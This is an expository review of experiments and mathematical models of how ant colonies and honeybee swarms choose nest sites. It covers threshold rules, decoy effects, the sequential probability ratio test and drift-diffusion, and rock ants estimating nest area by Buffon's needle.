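Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, prevented individual ants from comparing nests. They fitted two nests with automatic doors that read each ant's tag and stayed shut to any ant that had already entered the other nest. Each of six colonies moved once under this restriction and once with both nests open to every ant. Colonies took a median of 38 minutes to start carrying nestmates in both conditions. Three colonies had nests 45 centimetres apart, and all of them chose the better nest both times. The other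 three had nests 10 centimetres apart, and two of them split between the nests under the restriction, while all three split without it. The doors probably caused some of this splitting, because they delayed followers in tandem runs, and many of these followers then wandered into the neighbouring nest.

The door experiment shows that a colony can pick the better site when no individual compares sites. The desert trials with honeybees could not show this because they used identical boxes. The door experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, because few ants would have compared the nests even without the doors. When both nests were open to all, only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both.

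Ants that had seen the poor nest and could not get into the good one kept searching, as the threshold rule predicts. They made an average of 4.3 further visits to the entrances, compared with 2.3 for ants that had moved freely from the poor nest to the good one.

### What varied thresholds add

If all ants had a threshold of 5 and judged nests perfectly, every ant would accept any nest of quality 6 or 7 and reject any nest of quality 3 or 4. If their thresholds varied as in the model, 2 per cent of ants would accept a nest of quality 3, 16 per cent a nest of quality 4, 84 per cent a nest of quality 6 and 98 per cent a nest of quality 7. Each ant would still only accept or reject a nest, but the number of ants accepting it would rise with its quality.

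Errors of judgement make ants with a shared threshold respond differently to the same nest, much as varied thresholds do, so the model can separate nests of quality 4 and 6 without varied thresholds. With the same errors and a shared threshold of 5, 84 per cent of ants would end up with the good nest, slightly more than with varied thresholds. Variation matters more when every available nest is far from the usual standard. If the best nest has a quality of 2, ants with a shared threshold would accept it on about one in 740 first visits, compared with one in 59 for ants with varied thresholds. A colony whose nest is ruined therefore needs a few ants with low thresholds when only poor nests are available.

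Some evidence suggests that individual ants differ consistently in how hard they are to please. Robinson and colleagues had usable records of 38 ants in both of their emigrations. Of the 11 that switched or tried to switch between nests in the first emigration, 6 did so again in the second. Of the other 27, only 5 did so in the second. General activity did not explain the difference.

Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, measured thresholds more directly, though for food rather than nests. They offered workers of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* sugar solutions of 3.5 and 4 per cent, three times each. Of 336 workers, 307 responded consistently. Of these, 104 drank both solutions, 84 drank neither and 119 drank only the stronger one. When whole colonies could choose between the solutions, more workers drank the stronger one in all six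 colonies. Nearly all the difference came from workers whose thresholds lay between the two concentrations.

Counting acceptances can mislead a colony if many more ants visit one option than another. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* gives an example in which all 10 visitors to one option accept it, while only 20 of the 100 visitors to another do. The second option is worse but has more supporters. A poor nest close to home has this advantage, which shrinks as the ants that reject it search elsewhere.

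### Lone ants and whole colonies

If individual ants rarely compare nests, their colony may avoid mistakes that come from comparing. One such mistake is changing a preference between two options because an unattractive third option, called a decoy, has been added. Economists call this irrational because the decoy doesn't make either of the first two options better or worse. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt looked for this mistake in the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, their 26 colonies divided about evenly between two nests, and adding a decoy had no effect.

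Takao Sasaki and Pratt then gave the same kind of choice to lone ants and to whole colonies in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011). The decoy made lone ants switch their preference between the two main nests but did not affect colonies. A fixed threshold should not move when an ant sees a decoy, so this result is a problem for the threshold rule as a full account of individual ants. Lone ants evidently judge nests partly by comparing them. Colonies could avoid the effect because few of their ants see enough nests to be misled. *A Simple Threshold Rule* suggests instead that ants in a colony do use fixed thresholds. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* cautions that *Temnothorax* colonies resist decoys only in some situations.

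A colony's advantage also grows with the number of options. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) examined cognitive overload, in which more options lead to worse decisions. They offered *T. rugatulus* either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants mostly picked a good nest when offered two. With eight, Science News reports, they did so only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Colonies chose a good nest about 90 per cent of the time in both cases, according to Inside Science. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight nests, so none had to choose among all eight.

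Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, gave colonies and lone ants a choice between two nests and varied the difference in quality. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. In their mathematical model, both results come from positive feedback. When the difference is small, recruitment pools many uncertain judgements and magnifies a slight lead. When it is large, a lone ant seldom makes a mistake, but a colony can still commit to the worse nest if a few ants accept it early and recruit others.

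### A race or a tug of war

Decision times can also be used to test whether ants compare nests. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested two models from research on vertebrates. In the tug-of-war model, evidence for one option counts against the other, and the decision comes when the difference is large enough. Comparing takes time, so two options should take longer than one. In the sequential choice model, the options race independently towards a threshold. Two options should then produce faster decisions than one, because the slower run loses and its time is not recorded. Decisions should be especially fast when the worse option wins, since it can only win with an unusually fast run.

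The researchers gave lone ants and whole colonies of *T. rugatulus* a good nest, a poor nest or both. The nests differed only in entrance width. Lone ants took longer to decide with both nests than with one, as in a tug-of-war model. Colonies were faster with both, as in a race model, and the difference was clearest in the 18 per cent of trials in which they chose the poor nest. Neither model fits perfectly. For example, when lone ants chose the poor nest, having an alternative made no significant difference to their decision time.

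The lone ants' delay is further evidence against the memoryless rule. With the average acceptance chances from the 2011 model, an ant following that rule would need an average of 2 visits with both nests available and 2.7 with only one, if that one is equally likely to be good or poor. She should therefore be faster with two nests, but the lone ants were slower. The main difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.04), and the measured time included carrying the brood as well as deciding. But the delay agrees with the decoy results, which also suggest that lone ants remember and compare nests.

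The colonies' speed also suggests that these ants suppress support for rival sites less strongly than honeybees do with stop signals, because strong suppression should slow a decision between two nests. Some inhibition is possible, since another species of rock ant sometimes marks a poor nest, making the colony less likely to choose it later.

If two nests are nearly equal, a colony loses little by choosing the worse one, so it should decide quickly. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* notes that people tend to do the opposite and spend longer on close choices. Chan and colleagues point out that lone ants do this too. Colonies, however, take less time when the nests are similar.

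### How simple the individuals are

Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010), in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*, found that single workers can make the decisions that a colony normally makes, provided they can reach all the options in time. On their account, a colony handles larger problems and makes fewer systematic errors than a lone ant, but its ability to choose is not wholly new.

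Individual honeybees also make sophisticated decisions. MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, trained 20 bees on five colours. Each colour offered sugar in some share of the trials, from none to all, and bitter quinine in the rest. The researchers recorded which colours each bee accepted or rejected. Bees were more accurate when they accepted a colour than when they rejected one, and their fast acceptances were more likely to be correct than their slow ones. When the researchers replaced two familiar colours with blends that were harder to tell apart, the bees took longer to accept the correct one and made more mistakes. The results suggest that the amount of evidence a bee requires changes the longer she looks, a pattern also found in primates.

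The experiment shows how much processing a single acceptance or rejection can involve, but not how scouts judge a cavity, since these bees were choosing flowers rather than nests. The threshold rule is simple because it requires little memory or communication, but an ant must still judge the nest before she can apply it. Feinerman and Korman, in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, describe how a scout combines a cavity's volume, entrance size and light level into what seems to be a single grade. The colony relies on its scouts to evaluate nests because it has no separate way to measure them.

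Ants may still use their ability to compare when they have more time. Robinson and colleagues suggest that comparing nests could matter when a colony leaves an intact nest in search of a better one. They also suggest that an ant that keeps finding poor nests might gradually lower her threshold. An ant that knows two nests could also help reunite a colony that has split between them.

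## Colonies compared with the optimal sequential test

Ant colonies and swarms usually pick the better nest, but they could still take longer than the evidence requires. Judging whether they do requires knowing how quickly a decision can be made at a given level of accuracy. For a choice between two options on noisy evidence, the best procedure is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which gathers evidence until the odds for one of two hypotheses reach a preset level. George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed it independently around the time of the Second World War.

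### Stopping at a lead of eight

Suppose an observer has to decide which of two nests is better, and each signal points to the better one 60 per cent of the time. A signal for nest A is then 1.5 times as likely if A is the better nest as it is if B is (0.6 divided by 0.4). Because the signals are independent, these ratios multiply. Each signal for A multiplies the odds on A by 1.5 and each signal for B divides them by 1.5, so after any sequence

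odds on A = 1.5^(signals for A − signals for B)

if the odds were even at the start. Only the lead matters. Eight signals to none and 58 signals to 50 both give odds of about 26 to 1.

If the observer stops at a lead of 8, the chance of a wrong decision is 1 / (1 + 1.5⁸), or 3.8 per cent. On average, the lead grows by 0.2 per signal and the decision takes 37 signals. An observer who collected a fixed number of signals and went with the majority would need roughly 75 for the same accuracy. The sequential test saves time by stopping early when the signals are one-sided, but it can be slow when they are mixed, and about one run in twelve takes more than 75 signals.

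| Lead needed to stop | Wrong decisions | Average number of signals | Fixed sample of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 13 | 23 |
| 8 | 4% | 37 | 75 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 59 | 145 |

The required lead sets the balance between speed and accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test offers a better balance than the SPRT. Any test that is no more likely than the SPRT to wrongly reject either hypothesis needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

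The theorem is about averages, so another test can be quicker in a particular case. It also assumes independent observations and two fully specified hypotheses, here that 60 per cent of signals favour A or that 60 per cent favour B. If the signals are right only 52 per cent of the time, an observer who still stops at a lead of 8 is wrong in 35 per cent of cases, after an average of 62 signals. If the signals are right 60 per cent of the time but each arrives twice, a lead of 8 amounts to a lead of only 4 independent signals, and the error rate rises from 4 to 16 per cent.

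### Drifting totals and competing neurons

When signals are small and frequent, the lead behaves like a continuous quantity that drifts towards the correct answer while random noise pushes it about. This is the drift-diffusion model, the continuous-time version of the SPRT:

dx = A dt + c dW

Here x is the net evidence, A is the average drift, c is the strength of the noise and dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. The decision comes when x reaches z or −z. The model's error rate and mean decision time are

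error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

With values that match the nest example (a drift of 0.2, a noise variance c² of 0.96 and boundaries at 8 and −8), these formulas give an error rate of 3.4 per cent and a mean time of 37.2.

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model because it also fits human decisions. It predicts the long tail of slow responses in people's reaction times on simple two-choice tasks. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, compared six models of such choices and showed that five can be reduced to drift-diffusion. The exception is the race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach a fixed total is chosen, however close the other is.

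Evidence for the link to brains comes largely from experiments in which monkeys watch moving dots on a screen. Some dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction with an eye movement. Neurons in one visual area respond noisily to the motion from moment to moment, and neurons in a second area appear to add up these responses over time. Holmes, Shea-Brown and colleagues write in *Optimal Decisions* that firing rates in groups of neurons that control eye movements resemble a drift-diffusion process and rise to a fixed threshold before the eyes move.

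No neuron needs to subtract the evidence for right from the evidence for left. In the Usher–McClelland model, two populations of neurons with activities y₁ and y₂ collect evidence separately and inhibit each other:

dy₁ = (I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂) dt + c dW₁

dy₂ = (I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁) dt + c dW₂

I₁ and I₂ are the average inputs for the two options, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and w is the strength of the inhibition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives, apart from the noise,

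d(y₁ − y₂) = [I₁ − I₂ + (w − k)(y₁ − y₂)] dt

If leak is stronger than inhibition, the term with w − k pulls the difference back towards zero, so old evidence fades. With k − w at 0.1 per unit of time, evidence from ten time units ago keeps 37 per cent of its weight. If inhibition is stronger, the same term magnifies any existing difference, and early evidence gets too much weight. When the two are equal, the term disappears and the difference follows the drift-diffusion model, which weights all evidence equally.

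Leak and inhibition must also both be strong, because the decision depends on when one population reaches a threshold, not directly on the difference between populations. When both are strong, total activity quickly settles at a nearly constant level, so one population reaches its threshold just when the difference reaches a fixed size.

### Three models of nest choice

James Marshall, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, applied the same analysis to insects. Scouts committed to a site correspond to a neural population, and their number to its activity. Abandonment resembles leak, and the quorum resembles the firing threshold. They asked whether the difference in number between two groups of scouts, each committed to a different site, could follow the drift-diffusion model, as the difference in activity between two neural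 populations can.

Their ant model describes rock ants. Let y₁ and y₂ be the numbers of ants recruiting to each nest, and s the number of scouts still uncommitted. Leaving out the noise that the model adds to each rate,

dy₁/dt = γ₁s + ρ₁y₁ + σ₂y₂ − σ₁y₁ − α₁y₁

with a matching equation for y₂. The terms stand for discovery (γ), recruitment (ρ), switching between the nests (σ) and abandonment (α). Recruitment does not depend on s as long as any uncommitted ants remain, since the model assumes that a tandem leader can always find a follower.

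Taking the difference between the two equations shows the difficulty. For y₁ − y₂ to drift at a constant rate, the terms that depend on y₁ have to cancel, and so do those that depend on y₂. The first cancellation requires

2σ₁ + α₁ = ρ₁ − γ₁ + γ₂

The left side describes how readily ants leave nest 1. The right side contains γ₂, which depends on the quality of nest 2 and how easy it is to find. Ants at nest 1 would therefore have to adjust how readily they leave based on a nest that most of them have never visited. In *Optimal Decision Making with Limited, Imperfect Information*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Adams and Atterbury (2019) summarize this as a need for global knowledge and call it unrealistic.

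Even when ants can switch nests, the ant model does not match the optimal test, because each ant switches independently. If 50 committed ants leave the poor nest 1.5 times as readily as the good one, their numbers will fluctuate around 30 at the good nest and 20 at the poor one, because the larger group has more ants to lose. A drift-diffusion process would keep moving towards a boundary.

The two bee models assume that a dancer and a recruit have to meet, so recruitment depends on the numbers of both:

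dy₁/dt = γ₁s + ρ₁sy₁ − α₁y₁

In this version, a scout must become uncommitted before she can join the other camp. The camps affect each other only by competing for uncommitted scouts. As that pool empties, recruitment slows and new evidence shifts the balance less and less. If no scout ever abandoned a site, the camps would stop changing size once every scout had joined one. Marshall's group found that this model does not implement the optimal test either.

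The other bee model adds direct switching, in which supporters of one site win over supporters of the other when they meet. This adds a term (δ₁ − δ₂)y₁y₂ to the equation for y₁ and subtracts it from the equation for y₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the rates at which each site's supporters convert the other's. Of the three models, only this one comes close to the optimal test under conditions that Marshall's group considered biologically plausible. It does so when no uncommitted scouts remain.

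Suppose a swarm has 50 scouts, 25 committed to each site, and scouts abandon a site only when a rival converts them. The chance that any given conversion favours site 1 is δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂), regardless of how many scouts support each site, because conversions in both directions require the same meetings between rivals. If supporters of the better site convert rivals 1.5 times as readily, 60 per cent of conversions favour that site. With a quorum of 33 scouts, either site needs a net gain of eight conversions to reach it.

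This is the earlier example with conversions in place of signals. The swarm chooses the worse site 3.8 per cent of the time and needs 37 conversions on average. No other rule that used conversions as its evidence could be as accurate with fewer on average. Lowering the quorum to 29 has the same effect as lowering the required lead from 8 to 4. The match is slightly less exact when measured in time rather than conversions, because rivals meet less often as the camps become unequal. At 33 to 17, they meet about 10 per cent less often than when the camps are equal.

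A quorum rule can therefore carry out the best statistical test even though no scout calculates odds or knows how the other scouts are divided. The paper claims only that colonies "may also be able" to decide optimally, and it uses the result to predict how their scouts should behave if they do.

In *On Optimal Decision-Making in Ant Colonies*, Movahedi and Zamani (2014) argue that the 2009 model of *Temnothorax* colonies leaves out the quorum. If the quorum is important, colonies may do better than the model suggests. In Movahedi and Zamani's version, recruitment to a nest triples once its population passes a threshold, to reflect the speed of carrying. They also object that the 2009 model ends the decision when carrying begins, although ants can still change course afterwards.

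The objection about carrying is fair, since some rock ant colonies did redirect their move when a better nest appeared late. But Movahedi and Zamani did not finish the proof that their model is optimal. Their change triples the recruitment of whichever camp first passes the threshold. This seems more likely to take the model further from the optimum, because it magnifies an existing lead, much as excess inhibition does in the Usher–McClelland model. They also state that laboratory experiments show colonies usually achieving optimality, but the experiments show the weaker result that colonies choose well.

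### When some scouts give up

Real swarms do not meet the condition that makes direct switching optimal. Their scouts keep abandoning sites throughout the decision, which refills the pool of uncommitted scouts. In the New York swarms, many more scouts dropped out than switched directly to another site.

An optimum that exists only in a limit is still informative if performance declines slowly away from that limit. The 50-scout example gives a rough idea of how fast it declines. Suppose that, for every conversion, one randomly chosen scout gives up and then joins either camp with equal probability. These random choices carry no information about quality, and they tend to even out the camps because the larger one loses more members. With the quorum still at 33, the error rate rises from 3.8 to 8 per cent and the average number of conversions from 37 to 39. A swarm without these random choices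 could achieve the same 8 per cent error rate with only 25 conversions.

In that example the swarm needs more than 1.5 times as many conversions as the best rule, but chooses correctly 92 per cent of the time. A swarm could therefore be clearly suboptimal even if this were hard to detect from its choices alone. The loss is more serious when the sites are equal, because abandonment then causes the deadlock that stop signals can break.

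Stop signals also change the comparison, because they make scouts uncommitted instead of converting them directly to the other site. Seeley's group found this cross-inhibition in swarms only after the 2009 analysis had singled out direct switching. When two sites differ enough, the value-sensitive model of Pais and colleagues behaves much like drift-diffusion, and changing the quorum trades speed for accuracy, but the model does not reach the optimal trade-off exactly.

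Another technical concern is that the 2009 models add random fluctuations to equations for whole camps, and whether a model counts as optimal depends partly on where those fluctuations are added. In *The statistical physics of decision-making in insect colonies*, Hogan, Schlegel and colleagues instead derived both a colony's average behaviour and its noise from rules for individual ants. They used experiments with rock ants to build and evaluate the model, and examined direct switching in particular because of its importance in optimality theory. In a colony of a hundred ants, a few individuals can shift the balance, so modelling the noise accurately matters more than it would for a brain with millions of neurons.

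### Late discoveries and extra options

A monkey watching a display of moving dots sees all the dots at once, but scouts find cavities one at a time and may find the best one hours after the first. The drift-diffusion model assumes that both options start level, whereas a site that scouts find early already has a lead when they find later ones.

The SPRT can start with uneven odds if they reflect real information. An observer who already knows that nest A is probably better should begin with odds in A's favour and require less new evidence to choose it. Being found early is a poor reason for such odds, since a cavity may be easy to find because it is close or has a large entrance, neither of which makes it a better home.

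In the 50-scout example, if the worse site starts with 29 scouts and the better site with 21, the better site wins about 80 per cent of the time, down from 96. If the split is 32 to 18, it wins only a third of the time, although 60 per cent of conversions are still in its favour. Most of the Appledore Island swarms overcame late starts of this kind, probably helped by scouts that dropped out. Abandonment therefore can help when one site has a head start, even though it makes the test less than optimal when both sites start with equal support. As a result, a swarm in a forest that performed the ideal two-option test perfectly would sometimes choose worse than one that did not.

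Swarms often consider a dozen or more sites, whereas Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that the SPRT is optimal covers only two hypotheses. Statisticians have extended the test to several hypotheses, but the simple extensions become optimal only as the permitted error rate approaches zero. One reply is that a swarm's choice often narrows to two serious contenders, as it did between sites B and G in the third New York swarm. The two-option theory may describe that last stage reasonably well, but it does not cover how the swarm eliminated the other sites or whether it was right to do so.

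### Being right and getting a good nest

The deepest objection concerns what the test optimizes. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), one of whom helped propose the comparison, point out in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* that laboratory subjects usually get a reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. An animal choosing food or a home gets the value of whatever it chooses, so if it takes the second-best option, it loses only the difference in value between that option and the best.

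The test takes longest when the two nests are equally good, which is when the choice matters least. An observer who stops at a lead of 8 needs an average of 37 signals when each signal is right 60 per cent of the time, but 64 when the nests are identical and the signals are evenly split. Random noise then decides the outcome. If the colony has to take one of two equally good nests, it should do so at once, because waiting cannot make the choice more accurate.

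How much evidence a colony should gather also depends on how much the nests differ in value. If two nests are worth 10 and 9 units, and each signal is right 60 per cent of the time and reduces the payoff by 0.02 units, the best rule is to stop at a lead of 2. This yields about 9.6 units on average. Picking at random immediately yields 9.5, more than the 9.22 from stopping at a lead of 8. If the worse nest is worth nothing, the best lead rises to 9, even though the signals are no less reliable.

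Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall accept that the SPRT is still the right kind of test in both cases, provided the decision-maker sets the boundary correctly. Their formula combines a penalty for time with the payoffs of right and wrong choices, and a suitable boundary minimizes the total. But setting that boundary requires knowing the values of the options in advance. A swarm facing a new set of cavities cannot learn these values beforehand, as a person can by repeating a task a thousand times in a laboratory.

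They offer the model of Pais and colleagues as an alternative. The drift-diffusion model responds only to the difference between two options, so it predicts the same behaviour for two equally bad sites as for two equally good ones. In the model of Pais and colleagues, scouts can wait when both sites are bad and choose quickly when both are good, without a new boundary being set. Pirrone, Reina and Stafford (2022), in *Magnitude-sensitivity*, develop the wider point that decisions depend on the overall value of the options as well as the difference between them.

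Accuracy still matters under this argument. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall make an exception for life-or-death decisions, such as whether a foraging animal should flee from a possible predator. Choosing a nest can be almost as serious. Many more colonies survived the winter in Seeley's 40-litre hives than in his 15-litre ones, so confusing the two would be nearly as bad as the all-or-nothing mistake that the SPRT penalizes. Confusing a 40-litre cavity with a 38-litre one would probably do very little harm, but standard accuracy scores count the two mistakes equally.

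Colonies can also choose how much effort to put into gathering evidence, which the basic test leaves out. De Froment, Rubenstein and Levin (2014), in *An Extra Dimension to Decision-Making in Animals*, extended the SPRT so that an animal could put in more effort per unit of time to get better evidence. As the penalty for delay rose, the best strategy was to lower the boundary and increase effort per unit of time. Animals that could adjust both did better than those that could adjust only the boundary.

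A colony can increase its effort by sending out more scouts. If one signal arrives each minute, stopping at a lead of 8 takes 37 minutes on average. Doubling the number of independent scouts would halve that time without reducing accuracy. Lowering the lead to 5 would save nearly as much time but raise the error rate to 12 per cent. de Froment and colleagues predict that colonies will send out more scouts if, for example, an experimenter warms the old nest enough that the brood might dry out. The earlier finding that *T. curvispinosus* ants search more readily in a crisis fits this prediction, though that study was not designed to test it.

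### Evidence from real colonies

To test whether a colony is near-optimal in this sense, researchers would have to measure how reliable one scout's assessment is and how often new assessments arrive. They could then calculate the shortest possible decision time at each error rate and compare the colony's time with it. The 2003 experiments on harsh and benign conditions showed only that rock ants trade accuracy for speed when they need to hurry. A colony could do that and still be slower than necessary at every level of accuracy.

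Marshall and his co-workers obtained funding to test their predictions directly. The University of Sheffield's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insect Colonies* describes a three-year, £500,000 project that began in August 2009 and planned experiments on honeybees and electronically tagged rock ants. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects* explains that both were chosen because they decide in almost the same way, but with small differences that should matter according to the theory.

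The clearest of those predictions is that colonies need direct switching to decide optimally. In the rock ant experiment with automatic doors, an ant that the doors kept out of the second nest could not switch her support to it. Colonies started carrying just as quickly under this restriction and chose no worse, so direct switching made no visible contribution. With six colonies and an easy choice, a small contribution could have gone unnoticed. But few ants visited both nests even when they were free to, which suggests that rock ants do not rely on direct switching.

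Decision times also suggest that colonies fall short of the optimal test. The *T. rugatulus* colonies that Sasaki and colleagues timed seemed to run a race between options, which is the only one of the six models in Bogacz's comparison that cannot be reduced to drift-diffusion. In the example with 60 per cent signals, a race that ends when either nest has 38 signals in its favour is about as accurate as stopping at a lead of 8, but it takes about 63 signals on average instead of 37. If colonies really do run a race, they decide much more slowly than the optimal test because they ignore how many signals the other option has, though they are still faster than a fixed sample of 75.

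That result also complicates the comparison between colonies and brains, because brains do not all seem to decide in the same way. Sasaki and colleagues note that starlings choosing between two food sources appear to handle each opportunity separately, with no dedicated process for comparing them. On this evidence, a *T. rugatulus* colony decides more like a foraging starling than like a monkey judging moving dots.

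The 2007 honeybee dance records allow a rough calculation of how much evidence an ideal observer would need. The scout from the better box danced more in 81 per cent of pairings, so an SPRT that stopped at a lead of two such pairs would be right about 95 per cent of the time, after about three pairs, or six scouts. The New York swarms had between 47 and 149 dancing bees, but they had more sites to sort through and probably closer choices, so the numbers are not directly comparable. A swarm also needs scouts to discover sites and to guide thousands of nestmates to the chosen one, while the SPRT figure covers only the evidence needed to decide.

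## Estimating nest area from path crossings

Every account of nest choice so far has started from a scout's assessment of the nest. Researchers have worked out in detail how a rock ant might assess one feature, the floor area.

A rock ant looking for a nest has to reject any crack too small for her colony, but judging a crack's area is hard for an animal about 2 millimetres long. The cracks are thin, flat, dark and often irregular in outline. Şahin and Franks (2002) note in *Measurement of Space* that the floor is usually hundreds of times larger than the ant, who can sense only what lies close to her antennae.

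### Buffon's needle

In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon asked how likely a needle is to cross a line when it falls at random on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the needle has length l and the lines are a distance d apart, with l no greater than d, the probability is

p = 2l / (πd)

Laplace seems to have been the first to suggest throwing sticks to estimate π in this way, according to Cartwright (2021), in *La Baguette Mathémagique*. Anyone who already knows π can use the same experiment to estimate d, the spacing of the lines, and the spacing gives the area. If lines of total length L cover a floor of area A, each line accounts for a strip of width d, so A = Ld and d = A/L. Now cut a second set of lines, of total length S, into S/l needles. The expected number of crossings is

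N = (S/l) × 2l/(πd) = 2SL / (πA)

The length of the needle cancels out, so the pieces can be as short as one likes and the lines can bend. What matters is that the two sets are scattered over the whole floor without regard to each other. Rearranging gives an estimate of the area:

A ≈ 2SL / (πN)

If S and L are both 300 millimetres, a nest floor of 900 square millimetres gives about 64 crossings, and a floor of 450 square millimetres gives about 127. These are realistic sizes for a rock ant nest. The smaller of the two laboratory nests in *Universality in ant behaviour* measured 35 by 28 millimetres, or 980 square millimetres.

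### Two visits and a private trail

Mallon and Franks (2000), in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, proposed that a scout makes both sets of lines herself. On her first visit she lays a pheromone trail as she wanders over the floor. She leaves, typically for two or three minutes, then returns and wanders again, registering how often she crosses the trail. Frequent crossings indicate a small nest, so she can reject cramped nests and accept roomy ones by responding to the crossing rate, without using a formula.

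The ant may not need to count crossings. *Simulating the Evolution of Ant Behaviour in Evaluating Nest Sites* (Marshall, Kovacs and colleagues, 2003) describes a computer model in which the ant has an "arousal level" that jumps each time she meets pheromone and falls steadily in between. The level at the end of the visit reflects how often she has met the trail recently.

A scout has to recognize her own trail, because several scouts may explore a nest at once. If their trails all smelled the same, scouts would underestimate the size of popular nests. For example, if three scouts each laid 300 millimetres of trail on the 900-square-millimetre floor, a returning scout would cross the trails about 191 times and judge the nest to be a third of its true size.

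Mallon and Franks found that scouts recognize their own marks. Scouts normally spent less time in a nest on each successive visit. But when the researchers swapped the nest for an identical one that a nestmate or a foreign ant had explored, the scout stayed about as long as on a first visit. Moving the original nest and putting it back did not have this effect.

The researchers also filmed nine scouts on their second visits. Six slowed down significantly when they crossed the path from their first visit, and none sped up significantly. In the middle of the nest, the median speed fell from 5.8 to 3.8 millimetres per second. So most of these ants could detect the trail, as the rule requires. But an ant might slow down to smell a scent mark for other reasons, so we can't conclude from this what they did with the information.

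The two visits give only limited support for the path-crossing rule. Only 13 of 18 scouts made more than one visit before recruiting nestmates. The other five judged the area in some other way, crossed their own fresh trail within a single visit, or did not judge it at all. Marshall and colleagues simulated the rule with one visit and with two, and found no advantage in the second. Out of 200 simulated populations for each version, 45 evolved perfect classification of three nest sizes with one visit and 41 with two. Real ants may make two visits because they find it difficult to lay a trail and detect it at the same time, or they may return to the old nest partly to check the route.

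### Perimeter and free paths

An ant could estimate area more simply by walking round the wall to measure its length, or by noting how far she walks on average before hitting a wall, a distance called the mean free path. Mallon and Franks tested both ideas by offering colonies nests of different sizes and shapes.

| Nests on offer | Colonies choosing each |
|---|---|
| Double size / standard / half size | 7 / 8 / 1 |
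| Standard / five-eighths size | 15 / 0 |
| Standard / half size with the standard perimeter | 10 / 3 |
| Standard / standard with a partial barrier | 6 / 9 |
| Standard / half size with part of the first trail removed | 12 / 8 |

The first two rows show that colonies of 50 to 100 workers avoid small nests very consistently. A single ant may be less consistent, because several scouts contribute to each colony's choice and their errors can partly cancel.

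The third test examined whether ants judge a nest by its perimeter. Colonies chose between two nests with the same perimeter, one with half the area of the other. Ants that measured only perimeter should have found the nests equal, but 10 of 13 colonies chose the larger one. This is the weakest of the exclusions. The one-tailed p-value is 0.046, and a two-tailed test would give 0.09. The smaller nest's shape could also have affected the choice. For a standard nest of 35 by 28 millimetres, a rectangle with the same perimeter and half the area would measure about 54 by 9, and ants might dislike such a narrow space whatever its area.

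The test of the mean free path, the average distance an ant walks between walls, is more convincing. For straight walks scattered evenly over a floor, this distance is πA/P, where A is the floor area and P is the total length of wall, including both sides of any barrier. It is about 24 millimetres in the 35-by-28-millimetre nest and 17 in a nest with the same proportions and half the area. A 20-millimetre barrier down the middle of the larger nest would reduce the distance to 19, so an ant using this method should reject that nest as too small. Nine of 15 colonies chose it, but only 1 in 31 chose a nest that really was half or five-eighths of the standard size.

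A barrier takes up hardly any floor, so it should barely affect the number of crossings. The result therefore fits Buffon's rule, but it would also fit any other method whose estimate of area is unaffected by an internal wall.

### Removing half the trail

To show that ants use crossings, an experimenter has to change the crossings without changing the nest. Adding trail is impractical because each scout responds to her own scent, so Mallon and Franks removed some of the trail instead.

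The experimenters laid two acetate sheets on the floor of each nest. In the half-size nest, the upper sheet had holes over half the floor, so roughly half of a scout's trail fell on this sheet and half on the one beneath. After 15 minutes they removed the upper sheet, which they called a magic carpet, and with it half the trail. At the same time they removed the lower sheet from the standard nest, which caused a similar disturbance but left the trail in place.

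In the earlier example, halving the first trail to 150 millimetres reduces the expected crossings on the small nest's 450-square-millimetre floor from 127 to 64, the same number as in the standard nest. Ants using the rule should no longer be able to tell the nests apart. Twelve colonies chose the standard nest and eight chose the small one.

Eight out of 20 colonies is far more than the 1 out of 16 that chose a half-size nest in the first experiment, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But the first experiment offered three nests and had no sheets on the floor. The published tests do not include the proper comparison, a half-size nest from which the researchers pulled a sheet without removing any trail. With only 20 colonies, the true share choosing the small nest could also be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent, so the ants may have been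 fooled completely or only some of the time.

Removing half the trail also halves the total amount of the scout's scent on the floor, so an ant that responded to the overall strength of her own scent, rather than to separate crossings, would make the same mistake. She would still be estimating area from her trail, because a trail of fixed length leaves less scent per unit of floor in a larger nest. The carpet experiment is therefore good evidence that ants judge area from their own first trail, but somewhat weaker evidence that they do so by detecting crossings.

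Şahin and Franks simulated the experiment with a small robot in place of the ant. The robot estimated the half-size nest with a carpet to be even larger than the standard one. They suggest that some real colonies may have rejected the carpet nest because it seemed too large, or because the missing trail near the walls suggested gaps. The first explanation fits poorly with the original results, in which seven colonies chose a double-size nest and eight a standard one. An even preference would often produce a split of 12 to 8, so the result may need no explanation.

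### A first trail of fixed length

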